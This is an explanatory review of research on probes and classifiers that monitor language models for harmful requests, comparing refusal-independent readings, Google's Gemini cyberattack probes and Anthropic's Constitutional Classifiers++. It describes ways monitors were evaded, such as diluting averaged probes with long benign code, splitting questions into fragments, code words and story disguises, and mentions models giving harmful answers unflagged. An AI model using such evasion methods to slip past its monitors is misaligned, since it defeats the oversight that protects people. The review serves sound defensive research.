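Here is an invented example with four prompts and two possible monitors for model B.

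| Prompt | Model that refuses | Score from A's monitor | B's monitor, version 1 | B's monitor, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A's monitor ranks the refused prompt above the answered one in three of the four pairs, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. Version 1 of B's monitor gives the same scores as A's, as it would if both monitors' scores depended only on the request. It ranks only one of B's four pairs correctly, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and $\Pi$ is $0.75 + 0.25 - 1 = 0$. Version 2 gives higher scores to both prompts that B refuses. This makes $\pi_{BA}$ 1 and $\Pi$ 0.75, which shows that each monitor's scores track its own model's decisions.

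Mishra and colleagues computed $\Pi$ for 78 pairs of models. For Latent Guard, the median was 0.05 at the last instruction token and 0.42 at the last template token. For comparison, the median was 0.49 for the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word. These results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions in many more models than they tested. A tendency to refuse that all the models share would cancel out in this test, so the instruction-token reading could still contain one.

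A reading that is independent of refusal is useful only if it also detects harm. The researchers tested this on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones included misspelled, persuasive and jailbreak versions of known requests. The harmless ones included ordinary requests in jailbreak wrappers and instructions with violent-sounding words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

The researchers treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The researchers trained the probes and the first two text classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

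| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | last instruction token | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-counting classifier | text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
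| Latent Guard, same recipe | last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |

At the last instruction token, Latent Guard ranked harm less well than a word-counting classifier in every model. Training it on 20 times as much data raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The probes did better, but they only matched a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate small model computes from the text. On this evidence, activations at that token add little to what a lightweight text classifier can learn. This fits the earlier finding that probes often react to trigger words and fail on new data.

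Persuasive prompts were an exception. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind ranked them better than a linear classifier on sentence embeddings in all 15 models, by 0.11 AUROC. This fits the original claim that activations are especially useful against persuasion, although the probe used far more examples than Latent Guard does.

The choice of threshold also explains how monitors can catch so much in other tests. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe at the last instruction token flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that models had answered and 79% of the jailbreaks. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. The probe was therefore reacting partly to unusual phrasing.

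### Where the extra catches come from

At the last template token, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal. It beat refusal in 12 of the 15 models and did clearly worse in none. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ are the shares of refused and answered harmful prompts that the monitor flags, its gain over refusal is

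$$\text{gain} = -\pi\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}.$$

Qwen3-8B refused 28% of harmful prompts ($\pi = 0.28$). The monitor flagged 93% of the prompts the model refused ($h_{\text{ref}} = 0.93$) and 14% of those it answered ($h_{\text{ans}} = 0.14$). Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the model would refuse 280. The monitor would miss about 20 of those but flag about 101 of the 720 that the model answered. It would therefore catch 81 more prompts than the model refuses, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. The median gain across the models was 7.4 points, which need not equal the 12-point difference between the two medians, 44% and 32%.

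All of the gain comes from prompts that the researchers had counted as answered, and that count was unreliable. They had marked a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had marked as answers, a language model classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. For example, when asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence supports the claim, and the rule counted this as an answer.

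These 135 replies were sampled from all the supposed answers, whether or not the monitor flagged them. The researchers also read the openings of twelve replies that Latent Guard flagged at the last template token. Three or four of them complied outright, including a fake news report that predicted an earthquake in Tokyo. So the monitor catches some real failures, but much of its measured advantage probably comes from refusals that the phrase list missed.

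At the last template token, the linear probe's gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points when it was trained on 100 examples of each kind to −2.5 points with 2,000, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. A probe that reads a judgement of harm should improve with more examples of harm. Learning to detect harm made this probe track the model's decision less closely, and it caught less.

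The same trade-off appeared across all 38 readers. Those with a statistic of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over refusal, while those at 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10. It also appeared across layers when the researchers applied Latent Guard's formula to one layer at a time. The reading at the last template token was nearly independent of the decision in the first 40% of the layers. From about 40% to 50% of the depth onwards, it was associated with the decision and began to outperform refusal. No layer at either token was both independent of refusal and better than it.

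This is good evidence that detection comes before the decision, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants an independent check on the model. A reading that mostly predicts refusal works worst on the harmful requests the model readily answers. In one case, Gemma-3-12B received a request for the methods behind fraudulent activities, presented as fraud prevention, and explained common ways to fabricate invoices. Neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged it.

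The comparison is limited because each threshold depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model. Every reader also used a single token, so it would have missed a judgement of harm spread over many tokens.

### Probes in production

Two AI companies have reported better results with probes that read many tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses in its public Gemini models.

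Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average in a 40-token prompt is 2, and the probe flags it. An attacker who adds a million tokens of ordinary code lowers the average to almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In this example, the highest is 5 however long the prompt is.

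The table compares this probe with two others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. None of the three probes was trained on long prompts. The disguised attacks are requests that another Gemini model hid in a story.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed in conversations | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
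| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe nearly eliminated misses in long prompts, but it still missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks. Reading more tokens helps when a harmful passage is hard to find, but much less when no passage is openly harmful, which was also the difficulty with Karne's indirect requests. Taking the highest score also risks false alarms, since a long prompt gives a probe many chances to raise one. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

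Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Gemini as a classifier, so Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide clear cases and sent only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Attackers who adapt to the defence remained a problem, and training can also teach a model to evade probes.

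Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the activations of all layers at every token, in both the prompt and the answer. If $v_t$ is the list of all layers' activations at token $t$, the score that the researchers train is an average over 16 tokens:

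$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot v_{t-k} + b\right).$$

The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. A second change deals with exchanges that start harmlessly and become harmful later. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's training loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. A token with a score of −3 then gets about 1/150 of the weight of one with a score of 2, because $e^{5} \approx 148$. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with little penalty, but is still penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

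The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged the exchange. The success rate was about 1.4%, and higher for probes that used fewer layers. If the total includes attempts the model refused, the probe missed more than 1.4% of the harmful answers. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

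The final system used the probe to screen all traffic, sent suspicious exchanges to a Haiku classifier, and then combined the two scores. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Paid testers made roughly 198,000 attempts and found one attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

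Reading many tokens can't fully explain these results, because Karne's attention probe also read the full prompt and caught only 22% of the answered indirect requests. Training data probably matters at least as much. Karne trained the probes on 3,000 general prompts, whereas Anthropic trained its probes on a large set of exchanges about a narrow group of weapons, with labels from a stronger classifier. A narrow target also makes the task easier, because a monitor can flag a few dangerous subjects readily without interfering with most conversations.

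Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because a probe and a classifier shared fewer errors than two classifiers did. Karne, by contrast, found that combinations hardly helped. The difference may again come from training, since a probe trained on many attacks can pick up evidence that a text classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which could have made the combinations look slightly better than they were.

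### Monitoring the prompt or the answer

The monitors that Karne, Mishra and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues tested all classify prompts. A service can therefore block a request before the model replies, but the monitor must predict what the reply will contain. It also uses up some of its permitted false alarms on requests that the model would have refused.

A monitor that reads the answer has more direct evidence. A refusal contains nothing dangerous, so it can pass, and an indirect request may lead to an openly harmful answer. The invoice request mentioned fraud prevention, but the reply described how to fabricate invoices. *HARC* also reports that some jailbreaks suppress the harm reading before the model starts to write, which would weaken a monitor that reads only the prompt. Human annotators rated nearly all the sampled answers to Karne's softened requests as harmful. An answer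 monitor might have caught many of them, but Karne did not test one.

Answer monitors also have weaknesses. An earlier version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier checked the text as the model wrote it, and the prompt classifier was meant to block attempts to get around that check. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past this system. Attackers could split a harmful question into fragments across a long piece of code, so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also tell the model to use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

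Such disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic addressed this by having one classifier read the prompt and answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the first combined version. That is about half the rate, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Across all three systems that read both parts, including the final one with the probe, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts. This is stronger evidence of a lower rate, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

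Reading the whole exchange with a large classifier took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. Using the probe as a first filter reduced this to 3.5% of the compute the old pair used.
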